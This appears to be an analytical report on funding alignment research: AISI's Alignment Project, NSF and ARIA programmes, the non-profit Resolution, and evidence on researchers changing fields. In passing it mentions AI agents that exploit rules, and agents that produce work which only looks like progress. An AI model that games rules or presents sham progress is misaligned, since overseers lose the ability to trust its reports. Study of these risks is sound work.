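As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the case for publicly funding theory gets stronger, but the kind of theorist to look for changes. AI can now compete with people whose main skill is finishing difficult proofs. Economists who can tell which features of an incentive scheme a formal model must include are still hard to replace, as are experimenters who can test whether the model fits.

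### What would change minds

The stability assumption is a good way to test the theory because it predicts where debate should work and where it may fail. Researchers could sort questions by how stable their arguments are, train capable models on both stable and unstable questions, and compare the results. Sceptics would have to take the theory seriously if honest play won on the stable questions and failed on the others. If stability made no difference, the theorem would explain very little. Supporters should also lose confidence if most real arguments turn out to be unstable, or if Guan and Hou's result recurs with much larger models and longer training.

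Fully confirming a safety proof requires a record of use. Suppose 30 power grids each installed an AI controller with a certified chance of causing a blackout of less than 1 in 10,000 per day. Together they would run for 10,950 days a year and should cause about one blackout at most in that time. If the certificates were right and the failures independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.5%, so five blackouts would be strong evidence that the world model behind the certificates was wrong. Several years with one blackout or none would be the best answer to critics who say that proofs cannot establish how a system will behave in the physical world. Nobody appears to have run certified AI controllers on that scale.

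## Whether researchers from other fields produce alignment results when funded

AISI hopes that many of the people needed to develop and test alignment theory will come from fields that have never worked on alignment. A broad call for proposals helps only if newcomers take up a problem that matters, learn enough about AI to say something useful, and stay long enough to follow it up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund gives 32 newcomers £450,000 each. If half succeed at each step, 16 choose a problem that matters, eight of them learn enough, and four stay. The fund has then spent £3.6m for each researcher who stays, though the other 28 may also have produced something. If 80% succeed at each step, about 16 stay, and the fund has spent about £900,000 for each of them.

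### How much it costs to change a scientist's direction

Nobody has good figures for alignment, but economists have studied the question in medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US. Researchers can send NIH a proposal on almost any medical subject or answer a targeted call for which NIH has set money aside. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, much as AISI chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated.

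Myers used software to score how closely each funding call matched a researcher's earlier publications, giving more weight to rare shared topics. He then looked at who applied, adjusting for the number of rivals each researcher could expect. Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, which found that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1m a year.

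One standard deviation is a small step. In the study's online appendix, Myers describes a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Three possible next projects, each about one standard deviation further away, are a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. An auction theorist who starts to study the oversight of AI systems moves much further than that.

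Those prices don't seem to apply to alignment, where AISI received more than 800 applications for grants of fairly ordinary size. If they did, no government could afford to recruit outsiders. Part of the reason may be that medical researchers who change subject often need new equipment, with single items routinely costing more than $100,000, while a complexity theorist needs only time to read. A fund also needs only a few dozen volunteers out of many thousands of researchers. Those volunteers will be the ones who find the move easiest, so the fund doesn't have to persuade the typical economist.

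Unfortunately, those may also be the people whose existing work is closest to the call, or can be made to look close. Myers's results predict that a call will mostly attract such people. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme fits that prediction, since most of its grantees came from control theory and related fields and kept working on robots and vehicles.

Myers also found that targeted calls seem to attract more productive scientists, and he estimated that this might more than make up for the extra cost. But his main results concern who applies, so they can't show whether a newcomer learns a distant field well or is still working in it five years later.

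### The pivot penalty

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studies what happens after researchers move to new areas. It measures the size of a move, or "pivot", by how little the journals cited in a researcher's new paper overlap with those the researcher cited before. Across millions of papers and patents, the further researchers moved, the less likely their work was to be among the most cited in its field and year. This penalty has grown over the past five decades, and it also applied to scientists who turned to COVID-19 research during the pandemic.

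The COVID result is the most relevant to alignment because it concerns people who changed subject to work on an urgent problem. Large pivots also led to fewer highly cited papers, which counts against the hope that a few brilliant successes by outsiders will make up for many failures.

There are still reasons to doubt how far the penalty applies to alignment. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting more, and that the timing of rewards might explain some of the pattern. A newcomer might, for example, write a weak first paper but a good fifth one. The reviewer also questioned using journals to measure how far researchers had pivoted, which is a particular problem for alignment, where researchers publish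 much of their work as preprints and forum posts. Citations also partly measure reputation, so an unknown newcomer's paper may get fewer than it deserves.

Myers's appendix describes more encouraging research by Azoulay and colleagues. They found that when a leading scientist dies unexpectedly, researchers from neighbouring fields move in, and their papers are disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders apparently had good ideas but found it hard to enter a field that one person dominated. Alignment is young and its funders are inviting outsiders in, so it may be easier to enter than most subjects. However, the researchers who moved in came from neighbouring fields, and pure mathematics is far from the study of language models.

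### What the grants have produced

Nebraska and Augusta shared one of NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, for a project on verifying autonomous systems. Augusta's share was $270,913 and ran from December 2023 to the end of November 2026. Xiang planned to develop a new logic for stating safety requirements when a system's behaviour is uncertain, and to test it on small self-driving racing cars. The results he presented in 2025 concerned handwriting motions and image classifiers. Another of the first awards went to Matni and Pappas at Pennsylvania, for a project on robots that learn from surprises. Mallon reports that Matni and Pappas hope their methods will apply to many kinds of learning-enabled system, but they planned to test them on a four-legged robot and perhaps on drones.

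Neither team set out to study a language model. Nobody seems to have counted how often alignment researchers cite papers from the programme, but they probably don't cite these two projects much. That isn't a failure by NSF's standards, but it suggests that a broad call for safety research won't lead many engineers to alignment by itself.

The Alignment Project is a better test, but AISI announced its first grants only in February 2026. At least one paper had followed by September. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on a vast amount of text and the final tuning of its behaviour. In alignment midtraining, developers use this stage to teach the model about good behaviour, hoping that the later tuning will generalise better. For example, the developer of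 a medical chatbot might add thousands of invented documents about an assistant that gives patients bad news honestly. A stress test could then check whether the chatbot is also honest about money, or whether training on users' ratings undoes the effect.

The paper is useful work on a current question. OpenAI's alignment team had asked in a blog post that March how far such training generalises, and the paper cites that post and another that Anthropic published in May. The work is empirical machine learning, though, and researchers in that field needed the least persuading to work on alignment. It shows that specialists can use public money quickly, but provides little evidence about economists or physicists, who will probably take longer.

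ARIA's theory teams are harder to judge by their papers. According to ARIA, their 22 projects were together meant to produce a single document, about as long as a dissertation, that defines the languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. The teams could therefore publish dozens of papers on category theory and still fail. They will have succeeded if engineers can use the languages to describe something like a power grid and prove something useful about it. That depends on the software teams, which were not due to take over the theorists' work until September 2026.

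Daniel Murfet entered alignment research from outside these programmes and stayed. He gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to become head of research at Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. He now works at Resolution, which he founded in 2026 with Geoffrey Irving and others. Resolution describes that research as one of the few agendas to connect pure theory with applications to models with billions of parameters. Its founders expect the theory to identify "knobs", such as the best moment in training to influence a model's behaviour. The theory can't determine how to set them, so the founders look to scalable oversight methods such as debate for that. Their approach therefore needs both Murfet's mathematics and Irving's complexity theory.

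This is one success, described by the people who achieved it, and it doesn't show how many mathematicians tried and gave up. Leaving a tenured job is also a far bigger commitment than accepting a two-year grant. Resolution's founders say that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They have an interest in saying so, because it supports their case for a new organisation, but it is still an awkward admission from people who believe in theory.

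### Help for newcomers

Funders have tried several ways to make it easier for researchers from other fields to move into alignment. The cheapest is to describe problems in the newcomer's own terms, as UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) does for economists. Researchers seem to want this kind of help. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a six-week programme in late 2025, *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, partly because many mathematicians want to contribute but can't see a clear way in. AISI's question for economists attracted Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, but their results aren't available yet.

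Even a clearly written problem may be the wrong one to work on. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals have little connection with how developers train and deploy models. He thought theorists have the most impact when they choose topics that practitioners care about, make testable predictions, offer concrete solutions and consider the resources required, such as computing power. Researchers new to alignment can't easily do any of this alone.

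UK AISI therefore attached its own researchers to projects. It planned for each shortlisted applicant to spend four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor. Successful applicants could also discuss ideas with an alignment expert throughout the project. If each of the 60 projects used two hours of expert time a week, AISI would need more than three people working on this full-time.

In June 2026 Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, who were among the people best placed to provide this help, left AISI's alignment team to found Resolution, and more of the team planned to follow. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a private grant more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, although $52m of it depends on hiring and computing needs. A small part will go to outside researchers. But Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people early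 in their careers who need a lot of mentoring, and its founders accept that this could reduce such people's opportunities. The new organisation may well produce better theory than AISI's team could have, but the economists and physicists whom AISI recruited now have fewer people to ask for help.

Conferences are another way to meet alignment researchers. ILIAD, a five-day event on the mathematics of alignment, attracts more than 100 people and lets them propose their own sessions. AISI held a conference in London in October 2025. At the NSF grantees' workshop, according to Alur and colleagues, participants suggested competitions or benchmarks with a variety of safety problems, so that researchers from different fields could share ideas more easily. These exchanges could continue after an event ends, because a control theorist and a language researcher would have the same problem to work on.

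Resolution's founders think occasional meetings aren't enough. If superintelligence arrives in three years, two groups that exchange ideas every six months get six exchanges, which people who share a building can manage in a week. This is a good argument for putting newcomers and alignment researchers in the same place, but it applies less well to a professor who has students and a family in another country. None of the organizers of these events seem to have tracked how many newcomers later published on alignment.

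The terms of a grant may matter as well. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* draws on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, who often changed direction between winning a grant and publishing because of a chance finding, a failed experiment or a conversation with a collaborator. One said that some funders hold researchers to the original plan while others let them explore. Coburn concludes that funders who want to redirect research should not only offer money for a topic but also allow changes during a project, support collaboration and give researchers more stability.

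Interviews with 21 people can't show how much flexible grants help, and Coburn proposes an experiment to compare them with ordinary ones. Still, flexibility is probably right for newcomers, who are the most likely to discover halfway through that they chose the wrong problem. AISI's system of paying against milestones seems less flexible, but a research sponsor could soften this by agreeing to new milestones, since the sponsor helps decide how the reporting works.

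AI may make it easier for researchers to move into alignment from other fields. The midtraining researchers used it to find literature, suggest ideas and run experiments under their supervision. An economist could now ask a coding agent to test a theory on a small language model without first learning to train one. But the economist might not notice if the agent ran the wrong experiment, because newcomers lack the judgement to tell.

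### New research or a new label?

One objection is that many grantees will do the work they had already planned and call it alignment. They have reason to, because a familiar project is less risky and AISI's criteria include a team's track record, which favours people who have done similar work before. Matni acknowledged that his own project overlapped with existing work, telling Mallon that versions of it were "being done ad hoc all over the place". He wanted to turn those improvised methods into a systematic one.

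Funding existing work can still be good value. Eva Silverstein and Bruno De Luca developed their optimiser before AISI funded research on it. If it can steer training towards aligned models, it won't matter that it predates the grant. But if the project produces only a faster optimiser, AISI will have paid for ordinary machine learning research.

Outsiders could look for signs like these:

| Evidence | Suggests a new label | Suggests new research |
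|---|---|---|
| Central problem | It appears in the team's earlier papers, without the AI | It arises only with AI, such as an agent whose memory can be erased |
| References | Almost all from the home field | Recent alignment research as well |
| Tests | The same examples as before | Language models, or a model of how one might misbehave |
| Readers | Colleagues in the home field | Alignment researchers who use the result or find fault with it |
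| After the grant | The team returns to its old subject | The team continues, or its students do |

No single sign is enough to show that a paper contains an alignment result. A complexity theorist might solve an important problem about debate in a paper with few references to alignment, and anyone can add a paragraph about language models to the introduction of an unrelated paper. Most of the signs together would be fairly convincing.

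AISI also has the material for a more systematic check, because it asked applicants for up to five earlier publications or other outputs relevant to their proposals. An evaluator could use Myers's method to score how similar each team's new papers are to that earlier work, then ask alignment researchers to judge the new papers' relevance without knowing who wrote them. If a team's work barely changed and the judges found its papers irrelevant, the team would appear to have relabelled its existing research.

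### What would settle the matter

It is too early to tell whether funding researchers from other fields produces alignment results. The first Alignment Project grants are less than a year old, and a theorist new to a subject can easily spend a year finding the right question. The first NSF grants are only now ending. Negative results may take longest to appear, because researchers have little incentive to write them up. UK AISI requires a final report from every project, which should record failures, but it does not commit in its guidance to publishing these reports.

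A useful record would cover at least five years and include unsuccessful applicants. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving 41 unfunded teams whose proposals were good enough to be considered seriously. Suppose, hypothetically, that newcomers to alignment led 30 of the funded teams and 20 of the unfunded ones. If 12 of the 30 were still working on alignment in 2031, compared with two of the 20, the grants would probably be part of the reason. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in favour of the funded group only about 2% of the time. If the same share of each group were still working on alignment, the newcomers would have entered the field without the grants.

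A comparison of funded and rejected teams would be imperfect, because reviewers presumably chose the stronger ones. A future fund could solve this by drawing lots among proposals that its reviewers rate equally, as British officials already do for some awards of computing time. It would also need to compare the newcomers' results with those of established alignment researchers who received similar grants. Even if the money persuades economists to stay in the field, a government might have learned more by giving it to people who already knew the subject.

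## Whether breadth comes from the problem or from how governments fund

Results may eventually show whether economists and physicists were worth funding, but not why governments invited them. AISI attributes the breadth to the problem itself, writing in the official listing for the Alignment Project that solving alignment would take expertise from researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". The other possible explanation is that the range of fields depends on which officials write a call for proposals and how they choose among the responses. If so, a different office with the same budget and the same worries would have funded different disciplines.

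A government planning a new programme can sensibly copy the Alignment Project's list of fields if the list follows from the alignment problem. But if it reflects the interests of a few people at AISI, a copy would also leave out any fields they overlooked.

### The fields each programme invited and funded

| Programme | Who shaped the call | What the call named | What the programme funded |
|---|---|---|---|
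| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Officials in three NSF computing divisions | Probability, statistics, logic, program analysis, testing and verification | Control and verification, machine learning |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA's programme director | New mathematics for models, specifications and proofs; in a separate call, economics, law, social and political science | Category theory, programming languages, verification; six small sociotechnical teams |
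| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AISI, with two research funders | Any field | Computing, social science, and professions such as law and medicine |
| AISI Challenge Fund | AISI | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience | No published list of winners |
| Alignment Project | AISI's researchers and their collaborators | Eleven research areas, including economics and cognitive science | Mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and others |
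| AI Forge | The White House, DARPA, defence and intelligence agencies, and AI companies | Interpretability, control and robustness, with assurance added later | No awards announced |

The three programmes are broad in different ways. NSF's call covered many kinds of system, from hospital software to financial models, but stayed within computing and engineering. ARIA drew heavily on mathematics, with ten of its 22 theory projects in category theory. The Alignment Project included the disciplines furthest from computing. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has sections for economists and for cognitive scientists, as well as for people who train and test models.

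Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, helped to separate these meanings by adapting a measure from conservation biology, where it shows how evenly species are represented in a place and how distantly they are related. Applicants to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme choose from 1,238 research codes and give a percentage to each code they choose. The codes form a tree in which biochemistry and genetics are closer together than biology and art. A proposal scores 0 if it has a single code and close to 1 if it is evenly divided among very distant fields. A project split evenly between auction theory and machine learning would score higher than one split evenly between robotics and machine learning.

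Nobody seems to have scored the alignment programmes this way, but the score's two components, evenness and distance, are still useful. NSF's 20 projects are split fairly evenly, 12 to 8, between two neighbouring fields. ARIA funded distant fields through its sociotechnical strand but spent only about a twentieth of the budget there. AISI's announcement of the first 60 grants lists fields that are far apart, but not the number of projects in each.

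### The officials behind NSF's call

NSF's call is the easiest to trace to specific offices. Its four program directors came from the divisions of Information and Intelligent Systems, Computing and Communication Foundations, and Computer and Network Systems. NSF funds mathematics and social science through other directorates, but the call lists no contacts from them.

Program directors also strongly influence the review. According to NSF, they pick a proposal's outside reviewers, usually three to ten, and consider the reviewers' advice before recommending a decision to a division director. NSF looks for reviewers who know the fields in the proposal, so an economist who applied might well have had an economist among the reviewers. But few economists are likely to read a call from three computing divisions.

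It is hard to tell whether the breadth of disciplines comes from the problem or from how governments fund research, because officials decide which part of the problem a call covers before anyone applies. NSF's officials chose to ask for guarantees, and the call attracted people who know how to provide them. AISI also asked about oversight and incentives, and economists applied.

### How review panels treat mixed proposals

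Officials can also narrow a programme without meaning to, if their reviewers mark down proposals that combine fields. Bromham and colleagues obtained all 18,476 proposals to the Australian programme from 2010 to 2014, including the unsuccessful ones, which studies of this kind often lack. The more a proposal combined distant fields, the less likely it was to win. Their fitted curve is:

chance of funding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

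A proposal in a single field has an estimated 20.5% chance of funding, compared with 17.4% for a proposal with a breadth score of 0.5 and 14.7% for one with the highest possible score. The pattern remained after accounting for year, main field, number of codes and type of university. Proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better, so large teams don't explain the penalty.

Bromham and colleagues could not determine why interdisciplinary proposals were funded less often. Reviewers may have been unable to judge every part of these proposals, or the proposals may have been weaker on average.

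Even if the cause is bias, the penalty is too small to explain why none of NSF's 20 projects was mainly economics or psychology. If a programme received 400 single-field proposals and 400 with the highest possible score for mixing fields, at the Australian rates it would fund 82 of the first group and 59 of the second. Mixed projects would still make up 42% of the winners. The wording of the call probably matters much more than the reviewers' preferences, because it affects who applies.

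Later research suggests that the penalty depends on how funders organise the review. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, studied 1,928 proposals to COST, a European scheme that pays for research networks. COST has no disciplinary panels. Applicants name up to five research areas, and COST finds reviewers with matching expertise. Across 5,330 reviews, mixing fields made no significant difference to a proposal's marks. The comparison with Australia isn't controlled, because networks exist to bring people together and their reviewers may expect a mixture of fields.

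Seeber (2022), in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, suggests that panels might matter because someone who combines physics and chemistry has to send the proposal to one panel or the other, where it competes with proposals entirely in that field and may look like a poor version of them. An economist's study of incentives for AI agents could likewise look to a computing panel like a computing project with too few experiments. Seeber says the exact mechanism is uncertain.

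Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, observed grant panels at a wide variety of funders and interviewed panel members. Reviewers tended to assess only part of a mixed proposal and to favour approaches like their own, and discussion among them could reinforce these tendencies.

Researchers who work across fields may win more funding in the long run. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, analysed 44,419 grants from Britain's seven research councils. They paired 709 researchers who had won money from at least two councils with 709 who had similar records but had won money from only one. Over the next eight years, the first group won more and larger grants. But the data include no rejections, so the first group may simply have applied more often. These researchers had also already won money from two councils, so the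 result may not apply to an economist new to alignment.

Sun and colleagues also found that British research funding was becoming broader long before the government funded alignment. Among researchers with at least two grants, the share supported by more than one council rose from about 24% in 2006–08 to 29% in 2016–18. They link the rise to an official policy of encouraging research across council boundaries. Some of the breadth of British alignment programmes may therefore come from a national funding practice unrelated to AI.

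### Breadth by design

If ordinary panels are at best neutral towards mixed proposals, a funder that wants such proposals probably has to plan for them. UKRI tried this with a pilot scheme for ideas that its seven councils did not routinely fund, or that researchers believed the councils would not fund. According to UKRI, the scheme spent £65m on 68 projects in two rounds. *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a college of assessors that UKRI set up for the scheme and trained to judge work that combines disciplines. UKRI also chose partly at random when it had more good proposals than it could fund.

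UKRI considers the pilot highly effective, though it helped prepare the evaluation. The process was slow, taking about 13 months from launch to awards in the first round and 18 in the second. UKRI won't continue the scheme in its current form, so any breadth that depends on it could end, but UKRI has set up a group to apply the lessons elsewhere.

Davé and colleagues distinguish multidisciplinary research, in which several disciplines work in parallel on a shared problem, from interdisciplinary research, which merges their ideas and methods. AISI's Alignment Project is mostly multidisciplinary, which is an easier way to achieve breadth. It gave each discipline its own questions, so a complexity theorist could submit a proposal that was almost entirely complexity theory. Such a proposal would score close to 0 on Bromham's measure and might face little of the penalty, yet 60 single-discipline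 proposals could together make a very broad programme.

AISI's own researchers also did most of the selecting. According to UK AISI, its research sponsors reviewed every eligible expression of interest, and a panel independent of them assessed only the full applications. About 19 in 20 rejections therefore came before the independent panel was involved. AISI planned to finish reviewing the expressions of interest about a week after the deadline. A reviewer who has to read hundreds of short applications that quickly will probably rely heavily on what sounds promising.

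That gives the staff's interests a lot of weight. UK AISI acknowledged that many of its alignment questions concern debate and scalable oversight because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Geoffrey Irving had helped to invent debate. A team with a different history might have sought much less work from complexity theorists.

The staff's backgrounds don't explain every choice of field. Of the seven advisers on UK AISI's project site, most are computer scientists, and Marcelo Mattar is a professor of psychology and neural science. None is listed there as an economist, yet economics had its own section in the call, and at least one prominent grant went to economics. The problem itself is a good reason to include the field, since debate is a game with rewards, and economic research on how people exploit rules is relevant to AI agents that do the same.

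The absence of lawyers and political scientists from the headings is harder to attribute to the problem. When an applicant asked about governance and international relations, AISI replied that non-technical applications were welcome. But it had written no questions for those fields, and researchers who don't see their field among the headings may not apply.

One determined director can also produce breadth, as David Dalrymple did at ARIA. A panel of machine learning researchers would probably not have ranked ten category theory projects among the best uses of safety money. Dalrymple could fund them because he had a theory of why they mattered and the authority to act on it. He could also redirect the programme when his forecasts changed.

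### Resolution and private money

If governments fund theory and other outside fields only because of how governments work, private funders should behave differently. In June 2026, Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team helped found Resolution, a theory-led non-profit. Resolution is a useful test because some of the people who had shaped a public programme could now choose research with private money.

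The other founders, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, the singular learning theory group. In *Import AI 461*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark reported the launch under the organisation's first name, Sequent. The founders plan to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many in Berkeley and others working remotely from cities such as London and Melbourne.

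Resolution's founders argue that AI companies mostly react to failures as they appear, so they cannot tell when their methods will stop working. The founders want to have reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue outside them. They considered joining a company, which would have given them models, computers and security, but they feared that urgent short-term work would crowd out unusual ideas. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if all they found was evidence that alignment is very hard.

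The founders argue for one large organisation partly because they expect AI agents to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, which takes engineers and a lot of computing. Companies may also refuse to share their best models with groups that can't protect them, and a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. The founders think theory makes automated research safer to rely on, because agents have fewer chances to produce something that only looks like progress when an idea has to survive both a mathematical argument and an experiment.

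The founders name five areas that interest them, and plan to set up their first research divisions in some of these:

- scalable oversight, including debate and the complexity theory behind it
- learning theory, including singular learning theory
- heuristic arguments, which are used to work out what a model knows and to estimate the chance of rare failures
- game theory, including mechanism design
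- personas, the patterns in a model's character and how they change during training.

The founders expect these areas to fill gaps in one another. For example, game theorists may show that a debate has a safe equilibrium, but that result is useless if training never reaches it. Learning theorists could investigate which equilibria training reaches. Work on heuristic arguments has also produced conjectures that complexity theorists elsewhere might prove.

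Resolution initially hoped to raise between $100m and $150m. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave it $160m, part of it conditional, and is its only funder so far. Resolution reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project took more than six months from launch to first awards, though it had to run an open competition. Resolution's grant will pay for salaries well above academic levels and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models.

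Some of the scientists who had argued for theory inside government took the same case to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy, which then funded theory work. This counts against the idea that theory gets money only because governments spread their grants widely. It is weaker evidence that alignment needs theory, because the two funders did not judge the case independently.

The five areas the founders named overlap heavily with the theoretical half of AISI's agenda, but they leave out cognitive science and cryptography and include economics mainly as game theory. The founders may add other fields, since a handful of research directors will choose their own staff and directions under Irving. They say the final portfolio depends on who joins, which is close to the institutional explanation. The type of funding probably matters too. A grant programme can support one psychologist in New York and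 one cryptographer in Paris, whereas an organisation that wants its people to talk every day has to hire people with plenty to say to each other.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, helped pay for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program but didn't choose the winning projects, most of which were about robots and vehicles. The philanthropy's money went to quite different fields depending on who chose the projects. But the two grants were three years apart, and the philanthropy may have changed its mind about what was needed.

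In another case, private money crossed disciplines because the call for proposals covered problems from several fields. An industry-backed fund, whose 11 grants were announced by the Frontier Model Forum, asked for work on biosecurity as well as cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It therefore paid the California Institute of Technology to work on detecting dangerous proteins, which a fund for research on debate or interpretability would have had no reason to do.

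### A public programme that stayed narrow

AI Forge shows that public funding doesn't automatically produce breadth. NSF sponsors it, as it did Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but its challenges came from White House themes and from discussions with companies and defence agencies. Those challenges leave little room for economists or psychologists. Mandates to build national capacity can't explain the difference between AI Forge and the Alignment Project, because they give a government no reason to prefer one discipline to another.

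This case fits either explanation. DARPA consulted AI companies and got questions that suit people who work on models, as the institutional explanation predicts. But the sponsors also wanted something to demonstrate within 12 months, which favours experimenters, while AISI was worried about systems that don't exist yet. The two programmes differ both in who wrote them and in the problems they address, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

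### A comparison that would separate the explanations

To test whether breadth comes from the problem, funders would need to keep the problem the same and change who chooses the disciplines. They could give an identical description of alignment, including the time horizon, to a dozen small groups. Some groups might consist of computing officials, and others of economists, control engineers or social scientists. Each group would list the fields it would fund and write a question for each, without seeing the other lists. If most groups named economics, including those with no economist, that would support AISI's claim about the problem. If economists named economics and control engineers named control theory, the makeup of the groups would be the better explanation.

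Existing programmes can't replace this exercise because they aren't independent. ARIA and UKRI both belong to the coalition behind the Alignment Project, and Canada's part of it used AISI's questions. CIFAR brought in social scientists by changing the rules of its own programme. That is a cleaner test of what a funder can do by changing a call, but it doesn't show which disciplines alignment needs.

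To find out how much the review process matters, funders could randomly assign mixed proposals to a disciplinary panel or to individually matched reviewers. If panels funded 14.7% of them and matched reviewers 20.5%, the two ends of the Australian curve, they would need about 675 proposals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project received a little over 800 applications, and many of those probably involved only one field. Several countries would have to pool their calls, whereas asking a dozen groups for their lists would take a few days and cost very little.
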